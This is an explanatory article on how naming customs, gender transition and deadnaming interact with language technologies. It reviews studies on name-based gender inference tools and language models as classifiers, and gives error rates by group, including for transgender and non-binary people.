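# Gendered names and deadnames in language technologies

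## Names, gender and why names change

Language technology is software that processes text or speech, which often contain people's names. Name-based gender inference software guesses from a first name alone whether someone, such as a customer or an author, is a man or a woman. Named-entity recognition (NER) software marks the words in a text that name people, places, organisations and so on. Coreference resolution software works out which names and pronouns refer to the same person. In "Priya rang the clinic because she had lost her card", it links "she" and "her" to Priya. Developers train language models on large amounts of text to predict and generate more text, including pronouns.

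Much of this software assumes that a first name shows a person's gender, that gender is either male or female, and that a name lasts for life. These assumptions hold often enough that a program relying on them can seem to work. They fail especially for transgender and non-binary people, but also for a bride who takes a new surname, an Italian man named Andrea, and anyone whose name the programmers never came across.

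### What a name does

A personal name identifies an individual and places them in the categories that matter to their society. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, a survey of how language researchers use names, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note that these two functions sometimes conflict. The Chuukese people of Micronesia, for example, traditionally give each child a name that nobody else has. Such a name identifies the child very well but gives a stranger little information about the child's social categories.

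The categories that names mark differ from place to place. An Icelandic surname such as Gunnarsdóttir ("Gunnar's daughter") marks both descent and gender, while South Indian names often mark caste. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on names and gender, Pilcher cites a 1988 study by Alford that compared naming in 60 countries and found that given names conveyed gender more often than anything else.

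Names are also very unevenly spread over people, so a program's list of common names can cover most people in a country and still lack nearly all of its names. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of first names in Israel's population registry, which found that names with more than a hundred bearers covered 91% of the population but made up under 3% of the different names in use.

### Where the link between name and gender breaks

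Italian parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys, while German parents tend to give them to girls. Germany regulates first names closely, and a court had to settle the matter there. Suppose a man named Andrea Conti moves from Bologna to Munich. A program with Italian reference data (the list of names with recorded sex or gender from which it takes its probabilities) labels him male, but with German data it labels him female.

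The link between names and gender also changes over time. In the United States, Leslie was mostly a boys' name at the start of the twentieth century and mostly a girls' name by the end, so the best guess about a Leslie's gender depends on when they were born. Parents in the United States and Israel increasingly choose gender-neutral names.

Some names give no usable signal of gender. Alex is one, at least in the United States and Canada. Many Chinese names give none in Latin spelling, which drops the characters and any hint of gender they carried. Naming depends on community as well as country. Many Chinese people use a Western name at work or in conversation, and immigrant families often weigh a name that asserts their origins against one that will spare a child stigma. The name in an English-language record may therefore reflect how a family expects others to treat its child as much as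 the family's naming customs.

### Transgender, non-binary, deadname

A transgender (or trans) person is someone whose gender is not, or not only, the one assigned to them at birth. A non-binary person has a gender that is not exclusively male or female. Some non-binary people consider themselves transgender and some do not, and the Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* advises reporters not to call a non-binary person transgender without asking. Transition is the social, legal or medical process of aligning one's life with one's gender. It may include a new name, new pronouns, new documents or medical treatment, and people differ in which of these they want.

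Misgendering means referring to or classifying a person as the wrong gender. A deadname is a former name that a transgender or non-binary person no longer uses, and deadnaming is referring to them by that name, on purpose or by mistake. The Trans Journalists Association defines deadnaming a little more narrowly, as calling someone by their deadname against their will. The wider definition suits software better, since a program can print an old name on an envelope without intent.

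A trans person's deadname may or may not be their legal name. Many trans people legally change their names to the ones they use. Others have not done so, or cannot afford to, and their passports still show their deadnames. Some trans people never change their names. According to *Identity Values of Chosen Names in Transgender and Non Binary Youth*, a qualitative study, the most common reasons in the United States are that the birth name is already gender-neutral or that the person is strongly attached to it.

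### Why people change names, and what they choose

Gender transition is one of many reasons people change their names. *Making a Name for Myself* (Pranav, Gautam et al., 2026), a study of researchers and their names, also lists marriage, divorce, estrangement, privacy, immigration, religion and the wish for a name that automated systems can parse. Adopted people often get a new name, and someone who leaves a violent partner may change theirs to avoid being found. Colonial societies, including the United States, Canada and Australia, also forced Indigenous people to adopt Western names.

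On what trans people choose, the figure that later writers tend to repeat comes from a small survey. Obasi, Mocarski and colleagues (2019), in *Renaming Me*, questioned 55 adults in the United States: 17 trans-feminine people (mostly trans women), 20 trans-masculine people (mostly trans men) and 18 whom the researchers grouped as gender-nonconforming, which here covers non-binary, genderqueer and similar identities. About nine in ten of the first two groups used a first name different from their birth name, against 61% of the gender-nonconforming group. The names they had moved to looked like this:

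| Group | Traditionally feminine | Traditionally masculine | Gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-feminine (15 people) | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| Trans-masculine (18 people) | 6% | 61% | 33% |
| Gender-nonconforming (10 people) | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The finding that half of gender-nonconforming people who rename themselves pick a neutral name rests on five people out of ten. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths. Obasi and colleagues had expected neutral names to be more common in this group, and they call for more research. Even so, the results show that a neutral name doesn't establish that someone is non-binary, since a third of the trans-masculine renamers had one too, and that a gendered name doesn't rule it out.

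In the same survey, about half of the 43 renamers had taken a variant of their birth name, and some kept their initials because that made official paperwork easier. Roughly half had changed their name legally. All the trans-feminine renamers kept their surname, but 41% of the trans-masculine and 30% of the gender-nonconforming ones did not, so matching surnames is not a reliable way to link old and new records. Trans-masculine participants began using their new name at 19 on average and trans-feminine participants at 32, by which age a person has three decades of school, medical and tax records under the old name.

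Safety also affects the choice of name. Sinclair-Palm interviewed trans youth in Australia, Ireland and Canada for *Names as a trans technology*, which describes young people looking for a name that others will understand and that will keep them safe while they work out a new sense of who they are. Some non-binary people choose an ambiguous name so that strangers will assume less about them.

A person can also go by different names in different settings, which a database with a single name field cannot record. *Social transition in young trans people accessing gender-affirming care* (Buckingham, Tollit and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 482 people aged 8 to 17 shortly before their first appointment at a Melbourne gender clinic. Nearly 90% wanted to change their name or had already done so somewhere, but only 46% had done so in every setting the survey asked about. Changes in name,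 pronouns or appearance were most common online and among friends and least common with extended family, and there were 129 different patterns of change across settings. Close to 60% of the young people worried about bullying, prejudice or discrimination.

### Does the chosen name matter to wellbeing?

The study most people cite, *Chosen Name Use Is Linked to Reduced Depressive Symptoms* (Russell, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018), drew on a small sample of 129 transgender and gender-nonconforming people aged 15 to 21 in three US cities. Of these, 74 had a chosen name different from the one they received at birth. The researchers asked whether they could go by it at home, at school, at work and with friends, then compared the number of settings with scores for depression and suicidality, adjusting for personal characteristics and social support. Each additional setting was associated with 5.37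 fewer points on a 20-item depression scale, 29% less suicidal thinking and 56% less suicidal behaviour. Depression and suicidality scores were lowest among those who could use the name in all four settings.

All the answers came from one round of questions, so the direction of cause is unclear. A young person with accepting parents can use the name at home and may be less depressed for many other reasons that come with having accepting parents. Adjusting for social support weakens that explanation but does not rule it out. People who are less depressed may also find it easier to insist on their name, and the study was not designed to test this. Russell and colleagues treated name use as a stand-in for affirmation in general, so their results cannot separate the effect of the name from that of pronouns, clothes and the other ways people affirm someone's gender. They nevertheless write in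 their abstract that use of the name "reduces mental health risks", which a survey of 74 people at a single point in time cannot establish.

Scheim, Perez-Brumer and Bauer (2020) used a much larger sample in *Gender-concordant identity documents and mental health among transgender adults in the USA*. They analysed 22,286 responses to a 2015 survey and compared adults whose documents all showed the right name and gender marker with adults who had no such document. After adjustment, serious psychological distress was 32% less common in the first group, and thoughts of suicide were 22% less common. Suicide attempts did not differ reliably. When the researchers looked at name and gender marker separately, the associations were generally smaller for the name. This study also surveyed people at only one point in time, and those who had changed every document may have differed from those who had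 changed none in money, stability or health, in ways that the adjustment missed.

Morandini, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Is Social Gender Transition Associated with Mental Health Status*, used clinicians' assessments of 357 children and adolescents at a London clinic who had a diagnosis of gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between one's gender and one's body or assigned gender). The 60% who had changed their name were no less likely than the others to have a mood disorder, an anxiety disorder or a past suicide attempt. The researchers persuasively explain why their result differs from that of Russell and colleagues: they recorded whether a child had taken a new name, whereas the American survey measured where other people would use it. Their patients were also younger, more recently renamed and already in clinical care. They calculated that their data could reliably detect only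 an odds ratio of about 1.7 or more, so they might have missed a modest benefit.

Later findings are mixed. In Australia, *Mental health and wellbeing outcomes* links legal affirmation of gender to lower distress and fewer suicidal thoughts in trans young people, but finds no such link for social affirmation. Garcia, Toomey and Abreu (2026), in *Patterns of Pronoun Affirmation Across Social Contexts and Opportunities for Resilience*, surveyed 319 trans and non-binary people aged 13 to 22. Those whose pronouns were used at school as well as among friends had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and lower odds of suicidal thoughts, than those whose pronouns were used almost only by friends. None of these three later positive studies ties affirmation to fewer suicide attempts, so the 56% reduction in suicidal behaviour deserves the least weight of the 2018 findings.

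Reviewers disagree over the wider literature on young people. *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, which covers studies from 2021 to 2025, associates affirmed names and pronouns with better wellbeing. England's Cass Review, an independent inquiry into gender services for children, judged the evidence for social transition weak, as *Implications of the Cass Review for health policy governing gender medicine* describes. That dispute is about whether and when clinicians and parents should support a child's transition. A bank or hospital writing to an adult only has to decide which name to print, and studies of everyday name use and of identity documents are more relevant to that decision.

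### Outing

To out someone is to disclose, without their consent, that they are transgender. Deadnaming often does this, but a deadname hurts the person who hears or reads it, while outing harms them through what other people learn. The person may be absent when it happens and may never find out how others learned. Among respondents to the 2015 US survey whose documents did not match their gender presentation, a third had been refused service, harassed or subjected to violence, Scheim and colleagues report. Researchers whose old papers still show a former name also describe this unwanted disclosure.

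Transgender people can be deadnamed during routine health care. Of the 25 qualitative studies in the review *Institutional Violence Perpetrated against Transgender Individuals in Health Services*, 14 describe staff who resisted patients' chosen names and pronouns. One patient recalled that health workers used only his registered name, and that things slowly began to improve after he changed his documents. If a receptionist reads a transgender patient's registered name from a screen and calls it across a waiting room, and the patient no longer uses that name, the receptionist has deadnamed the patient and outed them to everyone there.

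Using someone's correct name can also out them. Garcia and colleagues obtained a waiver of parental consent for their survey because some of the young people were not out to their parents. Journalists' sources sometimes ask for different pronouns in print from the ones they use in person, and the Trans Journalists Association tells reporters to respect the request because the source's safety may depend on it. Suppose a sixteen-year-old, Maya, is out to her friends and teachers but not to her parents. If her school's software shows her old name everywhere, it deadnames her on every class register, but if it replaces the old name everywhere, the next report sent home will out her to her parents.

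## How software infers gender from a first name

Researchers and companies can use software to infer people's gender from their first names instead of asking them. A researcher with the names of six million scientific authors usually cannot ask, and a marketing firm with a mailing list rarely tries. Most tools look up each name in a table of counts by gender, though researchers now also use language models.

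### From a table of names to a label

Suppose a frequency-based tool receives the name "Leslie Hart". It keeps the first name, strips any accents, puts the letters into one case and looks for "leslie" in its reference data. Say the table holds 1,000 people called Leslie, 770 of them women. The tool divides one number by the other:

P(woman | Leslie) = 770 ÷ 1,000 = 0.77

The probability that a person is a woman given that their name is Leslie is written P(woman | Leslie), where the vertical bar means "given". Here it is 0.77. The tool compares this probability with a cut-off. If the cut-off is one half, the tool labels every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for 23% of them.

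If 77% of Leslies are women, a tool that uses only the name does best by labelling every Leslie a woman, which is right 77% of the time. Labelling a random 77% of them women and the rest men would be right only about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). The first rule's 23% error is the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any rule can reach with the information available. Extra information such as the year of birth can lower it, because about 92% of US Leslies born in 1900 were boys and about 96% of those born in 2000 were girls.

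The table in this example has no column for non-binary people, and neither do the tables that the common tools use. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) notes that such tools could not correctly label any non-binary person among the academics it studied.

A common free source of reference data is the US Social Security Administration's count of baby names, which goes back to 1880. It records the names parents gave their newborns and omits names people choose as adults. Researchers often reduce it to two lists. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) uses a list of 60,182 mostly female names and a list of 33,883 mostly male names.

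Genderize.io, a commercial service, returns a gender label, a probability and the number of records behind them. Users cannot inspect those records, and papers that rely on the service describe their source differently. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* mentions census statistics, while Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, mention web data. The source matters most for names from outside the English-speaking world. Kalhor and Bahrak ran the same names through Genderize.io and a rival service, Namsor, and got conflicting labels for 3.5% of the English names and 13.2% of the Persian ones.

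Some tools return a category instead of a probability. The free Python library gender-guesser, one of several tools in *The Legibility Gap* (2026), has six categories: female, mostly female, male, mostly male, "andy" for names that both genders use about equally, and unknown. Users must decide how to treat "mostly female" names. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) counts people with these names as women.

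A user who wants fewer mistakes can raise the cut-off. Many studies, including *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026), accept a name only if at least 95% of its recorded bearers share a gender. Others use cut-offs of 70% to 90%. Leslie, whose recorded bearers are 77% female, is therefore classified as female with a 70% cut-off but left unclassified with an 80% one.

### Names the table cannot settle

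A strict cut-off leaves ambiguous names without a label, and some names are missing from the table. One response is to guess whichever gender is more common in the group. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, tried this on three sets of researchers, in which 527 people had names missing from their reference data. Calling everyone a man matched the existing labels up to 77.5% of the time, because most of these people were men, but it mislabelled every woman.

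They then sent the same names to Namsor, which labels every name it receives. Its labels matched 72% to 77% of the time, no better than the blanket guess in two of the three sets and only slightly better in the third. Such a service can look more complete than its rivals even though its extra labels carry almost no information.

The other common response is to drop the person. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* excludes a publication if the first author's name is not on the study's list. Dropping people can skew an average if they differ from the people who stay, as they often do. In one of Van Buskirk and colleagues' sets, 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had common, strongly gendered names, so keeping only those names would drop proportionally more women. The final estimate was only slightly off, at 74.5% men against a true figure of 72.7%. The error can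 be larger in international data. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial services, finds that confidence cut-offs disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries. Cut-offs may also exclude non-binary people more often than others, if the tendency towards neutral names in Obasi and colleagues' small survey holds more widely.

Many people can end up without a label. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) classified 42% of 6.5 million authors as men, 26% as women and 32% as unknown. Women are 38% of the labelled authors. Their share of all the authors could be anywhere from 26%, if every unlabelled author were a man, to 58%, if every one were a woman. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unlabelled authors.

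An old name can also affect the label under that study's procedure, which collects every first name listed for an author, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If a database lists a trans woman under two forms of her former first name and one form of her current name, the procedure labels her a man.

When a tool can't assign a gender to a name, researchers can try another tool or look the person up by hand, but neither removes the difficulty. A second tool often has no better information about a rare name, and a person who searches the web for an author's photograph is guessing gender from appearance instead of from a name.

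### When the group differs from the population

A name table describes a whole population, with about as many women as men, so it can mislead when applied to a group with a different gender ratio. *Global method for gender profile estimation from distribution of first names* (Antonoyiannakis, Chaté and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gentlemen's club whose membership list includes a Carol. About 99% of Carols in the US table are women, so a tool wrongly reports that the club has a female member.

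The correction needs one more number, r, the number of women in the group for every man. If p is the population probability that a bearer of the name is a woman, then within the group it becomes:

P(woman | name, group) = r × p ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

At an engineering firm with one woman for every four men, r is 0.25. The probability that a Leslie there is a woman is (0.25 × 0.77) / (0.25 × 0.77 + 0.23), or about 0.46, although most Leslies in the country are women. In a group that is 1% female, even a Carol is about as likely to be a man as a woman.

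Small error rates also distort gender counts. Suppose a group has 700 men and 300 women, and a tool mislabels 5% of each. It labels 35 men as women and 15 women as men, so it counts 320 women. At equal error rates, more members of the larger gender are mislabeled, which inflates the count of the smaller one. A study of a male-dominated field will therefore tend to make the field look more balanced than it is.

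The correction requires r, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. Antonoyiannakis and colleagues solve for r by finding the value that best fits both the table and the full list of names in the group. In tests on artificial populations, this method beat name-by-name labelling, especially for lopsided groups and for lists with many unisex names. It estimates how many women a group contains, not whether a particular Leslie is a woman. It also covers only women and men, since other gender identities have no known clear correlation with names.

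### The cultural consensus classifier

Tables can also conflict about a name. Jan is mostly a woman's name in US data but mostly a man's name worldwide. Van Buskirk and colleagues gathered 36 public sources, including the Social Security list, a database of Olympic athletes and Wikidata, which together cover more than 150 countries and 500,000 names. To combine them, they adapted cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s to estimate a community's shared beliefs from individual informants' answers. The method needs no answer key because it works out the consensus from those answers, giving more weight to informants who usually agree with it.

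Here the informants are the 36 sources. Each has a competence, c, which is the probability that it gives the consensus answer for any name. For a given name, let x be 1 if a source lists the name as female and 0 if it lists it as male. The classifier calculates two products over all the sources:

F = product of [x × c + (1 − x) × (1 − c)]

M = product of [x × (1 − c) + (1 − x) × c]

F measures how likely this pattern of answers would be if the consensus were female. Each source that lists the name as female contributes its competence, and each source that lists it as male contributes one minus its competence. M does the same on the assumption that the consensus is male. The probability that the consensus is female, z, is then:

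z = F ÷ (F + M)

If three sources each have a competence of 0.9, and two list a name as female and one as male, then F is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and M is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. So z is 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 0.009), or 0.9.

This calculation needs the competences, which nobody knows in advance. The classifier estimates each of them from the source's agreement with the consensus:

c = average, over all names, of [x × z + (1 − x) × (1 − z)]

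On the name above, the two sources that listed it as female score 0.9 and the other scores 0.1. A source's average score over all its names becomes its new competence. The classifier then recalculates every z from the new competences and the competences from the new z values, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. Statisticians call this expectation-maximisation. Van Buskirk and colleagues start every competence at 0.9 and report that any starting value above 0.5 leads to the same result.

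The loop matters when sources differ in quality. If the dissenting source's competence falls to 0.6, z for the same name rises from 0.9 to 0.98. If its competence is instead 0.95 and that of the other two sources falls to 0.7, z drops to 0.22 because the dissenting source now outweighs them.

A source's competence here means its agreement with the other sources, so the loop cannot detect a mistake that most of them share. The value of z also does not measure how evenly a name is split between women and men. If 58% of the Leslies in each of ten sources are women, and each source therefore lists the name as female, z will be very close to 1 even though 42% of the Leslies are men.

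On the three sets of researchers, the classifier's labels matched the existing ones about 96% of the time. On one of these sets, four paid services scored between 93.8% and 95.4%, and the free classifier also reached 95.4% but left 3% of people unlabelled. A plain average of the 36 sources did practically as well as the weighted version and agreed with it for more than 99% of people. The number of sources made more difference than the weighting. In the set used to test the paid services, the Social Security list alone could label only 82% of people, while the average of all 36 sources labelled 97% and was also more accurate.

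These percentages measure agreement with earlier labels, which for two of the three sets came mostly from photographs, personal web pages or the annotators' knowledge. The third set's labels came from a survey, but the researchers left out the fewer than 1% of respondents who answered "other identity" or declined to say. A direct check needs people's self-reported gender. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses self-reports collected from scholars.

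### Measuring how much a name reveals

To judge whether a name is worth classifying, Van Buskirk and colleagues use its entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a share p of a name's bearers are women, the entropy is:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A name's entropy is 0 when every bearer has the same gender and 1 when the name is split evenly between women and men. They call a name informative if its entropy is at most 0.47 bits, the value at a 90% majority. If a Leslie is 77% likely to be a woman, the name's entropy is about 0.78 bits, so it counts as uninformative. From their own worldwide data, they predict that a classifier will get the gender of 42% of Leslies wrong, which corresponds to an entropy of about 0.98 bits.

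An uninformative name may become informative once the country or decade is known. Jean is usually a man's name in France and a woman's name in the United States. The researchers therefore recalculate the entropy within each country and each decade, then take one weighted average across countries and another across decades. If either average is 0.47 bits or less, they call the name "conditionally gendered". Otherwise they call it "weakly gendered", as with Leslie.

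Between 76% and 88% of the people in the three sets had common, strongly gendered names, and the classifier's labels matched for about 99% of them. The labels matched for 78% to 85% of people with conditionally gendered names and about 70% of people with weakly gendered names. The headline figure of 96% therefore mostly reflects how many common, strongly gendered names the list contains. Guessing a person's country from their full name and then using that country's table did not consistently improve the results, because it changed the label in only about one case in eight.

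The released classifier applies a simpler cut-off. It measures uncertainty as the distance between p and whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer, so that a 77% Leslie scores 0.23, and returns "unknown" for names above a limit. Chen and Yan (2025), in *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines*, tested several limits on 1,069 authors at a computer security conference whose gender they had on record. Converted into numbers of people, their results are:

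| Highest uncertainty allowed | No label | Wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 187 | 15 | 867 |
| 0.2 | 132 | 22 | 915 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 27 | 936 |
| No limit | 39 | 52 | 978 |

Removing the strictest limit labels 148 more people, and 37 of those labels are wrong. The classifier can also set the limit itself, choosing the lowest one that labels more than 85% of the names. A list with many ambiguous names raises this limit, so the same person may be labeled "unknown" in one study and "woman" in another.

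### Language models as classifiers

A researcher can ask a language model instead of using the tables. The model produces an answer from patterns in its training text rather than looking up the name in a list, and the researcher usually sees only the answer.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines whether US economists avoided certain topics after the government began flagging words in research grants in 2025. To compare men and women, the researchers gave each author's name to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had it choose between male, mostly male, mostly female, female, and impossible to know. They then merged the "mostly" answers with "male" and "female" and treated "impossible to know" as missing. Merging removes the uncertainty that an answer such as "mostly female" for Leslie would have recorded.

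One study found no strong evidence that men and women responded differently. Its appendix on gender includes the prompt but reports no test of the gender labels, although the researchers checked the model's labels for research topics in detail. Mislabelling people tends to make two groups look more alike, so errors in the gender labels could have hidden a real difference.

In other tests, language models have done about as well as older tools or better. *Gender Inference* (2023) compared ChatGPT with commercial services and found it at least as good as Namsor, the best of them. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), a rule-based tool agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample of usernames, and two small language models agreed on 88% and 80%. The judges saw only the names, so the test measures whether a model guesses as people do. For *Gendered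 Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), researchers drew 50 male and 50 female names from each Japanese list they tested, and GPT-4o mini classified an average of 94% correctly. Lists that assign each name a single gender cannot show how a model handles names used by both men and women.

### Ten thousand Chinese names

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, ran a harder test with 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. The names came from a dataset covering about 30 million shareholders of Chinese companies, which gives the proportion of women among people with each name. The researchers drew equal numbers of names from four bands, from mostly male to mostly female, so their sample contains many more ambiguous names than a typical list of Chinese people would.

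They gave the names to two conventional tools, Genderize.io and an R package that uses Social Security data, and to three language models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 2.5 7B, which they ran on a laptop. They prompted the models to answer male, female or unknown. In the table below, coverage is the share of names for which a tool returns a usable label, and the other columns count only those labelled names.

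| Tool | Coverage | Label matches the name's majority gender | Label is right for a bearer of the name | Best possible score for a bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79.3% | 70.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| R package | 3.8% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.2% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 84.2% |

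Much of the language models' large lead over Genderize.io on labelled names arises because the tools labelled different names. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4% of the time. On the names that both Gemini and Genderize.io labelled, Gemini matched it 87.7% of the time and Genderize.io 80.9%, a much smaller gap than in the table.

A tool looks more accurate when it leaves out hard names. Suppose it gets 95 of 100 easy names right and 55 of 100 hard ones. If it labels all 200, it is right 75% of the time. If it returns "unknown" for the hard ones, its accuracy on the names it labels rises to 95%. Its predictions haven't improved, and it labels 95 names correctly instead of 150.

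How often a language model labels a name depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In a trial on 200 names, Haiku labelled 8% of them and matched the majority gender for 94% of those. When the prompt asked which gender more commonly has the name, Haiku labelled every name but matched the majority for only 55%, barely better than chance. Under the same change, Gemini's coverage rose from 26% to 81% and its score fell from 94% to 81%, so it seems to have learned more about Chinese names than Haiku. Gemini also labelled about a quarter of the names that Genderize.io could not, and matched the majority for 87.7% of those. Because wording has this effect, readers cannot interpret a study's accuracy figures unless it publishes its prompt.

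Pipal and colleagues call any missing label a "refusal", but on this task the models almost never declined to answer. Nearly all the missing labels were "unknown", an option the prompt offered.

Haiku's caution also meant that it labelled only 10% of the mostly female names as female, compared with 41% for Gemini and 62% for Genderize.io. Of the names Haiku did label female, 92% were mostly female, compared with 69% for Genderize.io. Haiku may therefore suit a researcher who wants to avoid mislabelling anyone better than one who wants to count women.

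### Right about the name, wrong about the person

The last three columns of the table separate two targets that reports of accuracy often conflate, a name's majority gender and the gender of an individual bearer. If 60% of the people with a certain Pinyin name are women, a tool that returns "female" matches the majority gender but is right for only 60% of the people with that name. A perfect tool could match the majority for every name in the sample, but it could be right for at most 79.7% of individual bearers, the average size of the majority.

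For names where 50% to 60% of the people with the name share a gender, each of the three tools guessed a person's gender correctly between 51% and 52% of the time, compared with a best possible score of 55.5%. The tools date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model might recognise more names, but it could not exceed that limit without more information, such as the name's Chinese characters or the person's own answer.

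Even if most people named Leslie are women, the gender label on Leslie Hart's record may be wrong. The tool's probability describes the people in its table, and the name is its only evidence about this Leslie. For a trans person, the gender that a table associates with their name may have nothing to do with their own.

### What missing labels do to a result

When a classifier leaves people unlabelled, the sample shrinks. If the reason they are unlabelled is related to what the researcher is studying, the results are also biased, even when every label is correct.

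Pipal and colleagues measured this for race, using 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter register records self-reported race. Haiku labelled about half of them. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by about 6 years. Roughly 4.4 of those extra years arose because Haiku answered "unknown" more often for older Black voters. When the researchers filled in the missing labels with a conventional tool, the error in the age gap almost disappeared. The combined labels still badly understated the difference between the shares of White and Black voters who were registered Democrats, because many of the labels were wrong.

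They did not run this test for gender, but missing labels could bias a gender study in the same way. Suppose a study compares how often researchers cite men and women, and its classifier returns "unknown" for most Chinese names. The comparison then mostly describes scientists with Western names, and if the citation gap is different in China, the study will miss it. Pipal and colleagues recommend reporting coverage for each group, comparing tools on the same names and checking the labels against a subsample of people whose identity the researcher knows.

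## Who is misgendered, and whether the inference is justified

Checking a name tool against self-reported gender in each group requires a large survey, because some of the groups with the most errors are small. In *What's in a Name?*, a blog post about their study, Lockhart and colleagues explain that they surveyed authors for another reason. They wanted to relate authors' publications to their sexuality, disability and class background, which they had to ask about. They expected their check of the gender tools to take up one paragraph of a methods section.

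### Errors by group

The researchers wrote to 139,882 people who had recently published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) took the survey. One question let respondents choose man, woman or non-binary, or describe their gender in their own words. A separate question asked whether they considered themselves transgender, so a trans woman could answer "woman" and "yes", and a non-binary person who doesn't use the word transgender could answer "no". The researchers gave four tools each respondent's name as it appears on their articles, in plain Latin letters. A label counted as an error if it differed from the respondent's answer.

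Genderize.io, the most popular of the four, mislabelled 4.6% of people. The most accurate, an R package, mislabelled 4.4%. The rates for particular groups were very different:

| Respondents | Share that Genderize.io misgendered |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Men | about 2% (calculated) |
| Women | about 7% (calculated) |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
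| Non-binary people | 100% |

The tool misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, misgendering 7% of women and 2% of men. These rates are calculated from that ratio, the overall rate and the group sizes in one of the article's charts (10,656 men, 7,540 women and 150 non-binary people). The article's text counts 139 non-binary respondents, but using that number would barely change the rates.

Non-binary people were under 1% of those labelled but accounted for about a sixth of all the errors. It is harder to explain why Genderize.io misgendered queer and pansexual respondents much more often than gay and bisexual ones. It also misgendered disabled respondents more often than others, partly because trans and non-binary people report disabilities more often than average. Among cisgender people (those who are not transgender) the disability gap was still 60%, and Lockhart and colleagues don't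 claim to know why. A researcher who compares disabled and non-disabled scholars by inferred gender would be using a variable that is wrong more often for the disabled scholars.

The test was lenient in that the researchers left out every name for which a tool returned no label. They also repeated the analysis using only labels with at least 99% confidence, and large differences between groups remained. The low response rate is a bigger worry for the overall figure of 4.6% than for the group figures. A different mix of respondents would change the overall figure, but it would change the rate for Chinese women only if the Chinese women who replied had names unusual for their group.

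### Trans men, trans women and non-binary people

Genderize.io's 57% error rate comes mostly from non-binary people, and the tool misgendered few trans men and trans women. It labelled the names of 97 transgender respondents and misgendered about 55 of them. Of those 55, 92%, or about 51, were non-binary. Since 53% of all the transgender respondents were non-binary, about 46 of the 97 were not, and the tool misgendered only four or five of them.

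The error rate for trans men and trans women together was roughly one in ten. This figure is calculated from the published percentages, of which Lockhart and colleagues directly report only the 8% rate for trans men. With so few people, the true combined rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%, so the data can't show whether the tool does worse with trans women than with other women.

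This low rate is not surprising. In Obasi and colleagues' small survey, most trans men and trans women who renamed themselves chose a name that others would associate with their gender. A tool given the new name will make the same association. If an author's articles still carry her former first name, the tool will label that name instead, and the label will usually be wrong.

Among respondents who had changed their first name, Lockhart and colleagues found that Genderize.io misgendered 1% of men, 9% of women and 69% of transgender people of any gender. The 69% could reflect how many of the transgender people were non-binary, rather than an effect of changing names. If the tool is wrong about every non-binary person and about one in ten trans men and women, it would misgender about 69% of a group that was two-thirds non-binary. The gap between men and women is also hard to interpret, because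 the tool used whichever name was on the articles, old or new.

A second survey, of computer science professors in the United States, also found that every non-binary respondent had been mislabelled. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* labelled 5,670 professors by gender, using Van Buskirk and colleagues' classifier wherever it was confident enough and student assistants' impressions of a photograph for everyone else. The labels matched 794 of 811 professors' own answers, or 98%, and were right for every woman. The 17 errors were two men for whom the assistants had found no photograph and all 15 non-binary respondents.

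The photographs would have helped a little, because the students had used them to mark three of the 15 as non-binary. But the name step came first and had already labelled those three as men or women. The 98% is probably also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the classifier's cut-offs to fit the same survey answers.

The procedure labelled eight people non-binary in the full set of 5,670. If non-binary professors were as common in the full set as among the survey's respondents, there would be about 105. That figure could be too high, because non-binary professors may have been more likely to answer a survey about gender. But the procedure found none of the 15 known cases, so its count of eight is not a usable estimate.

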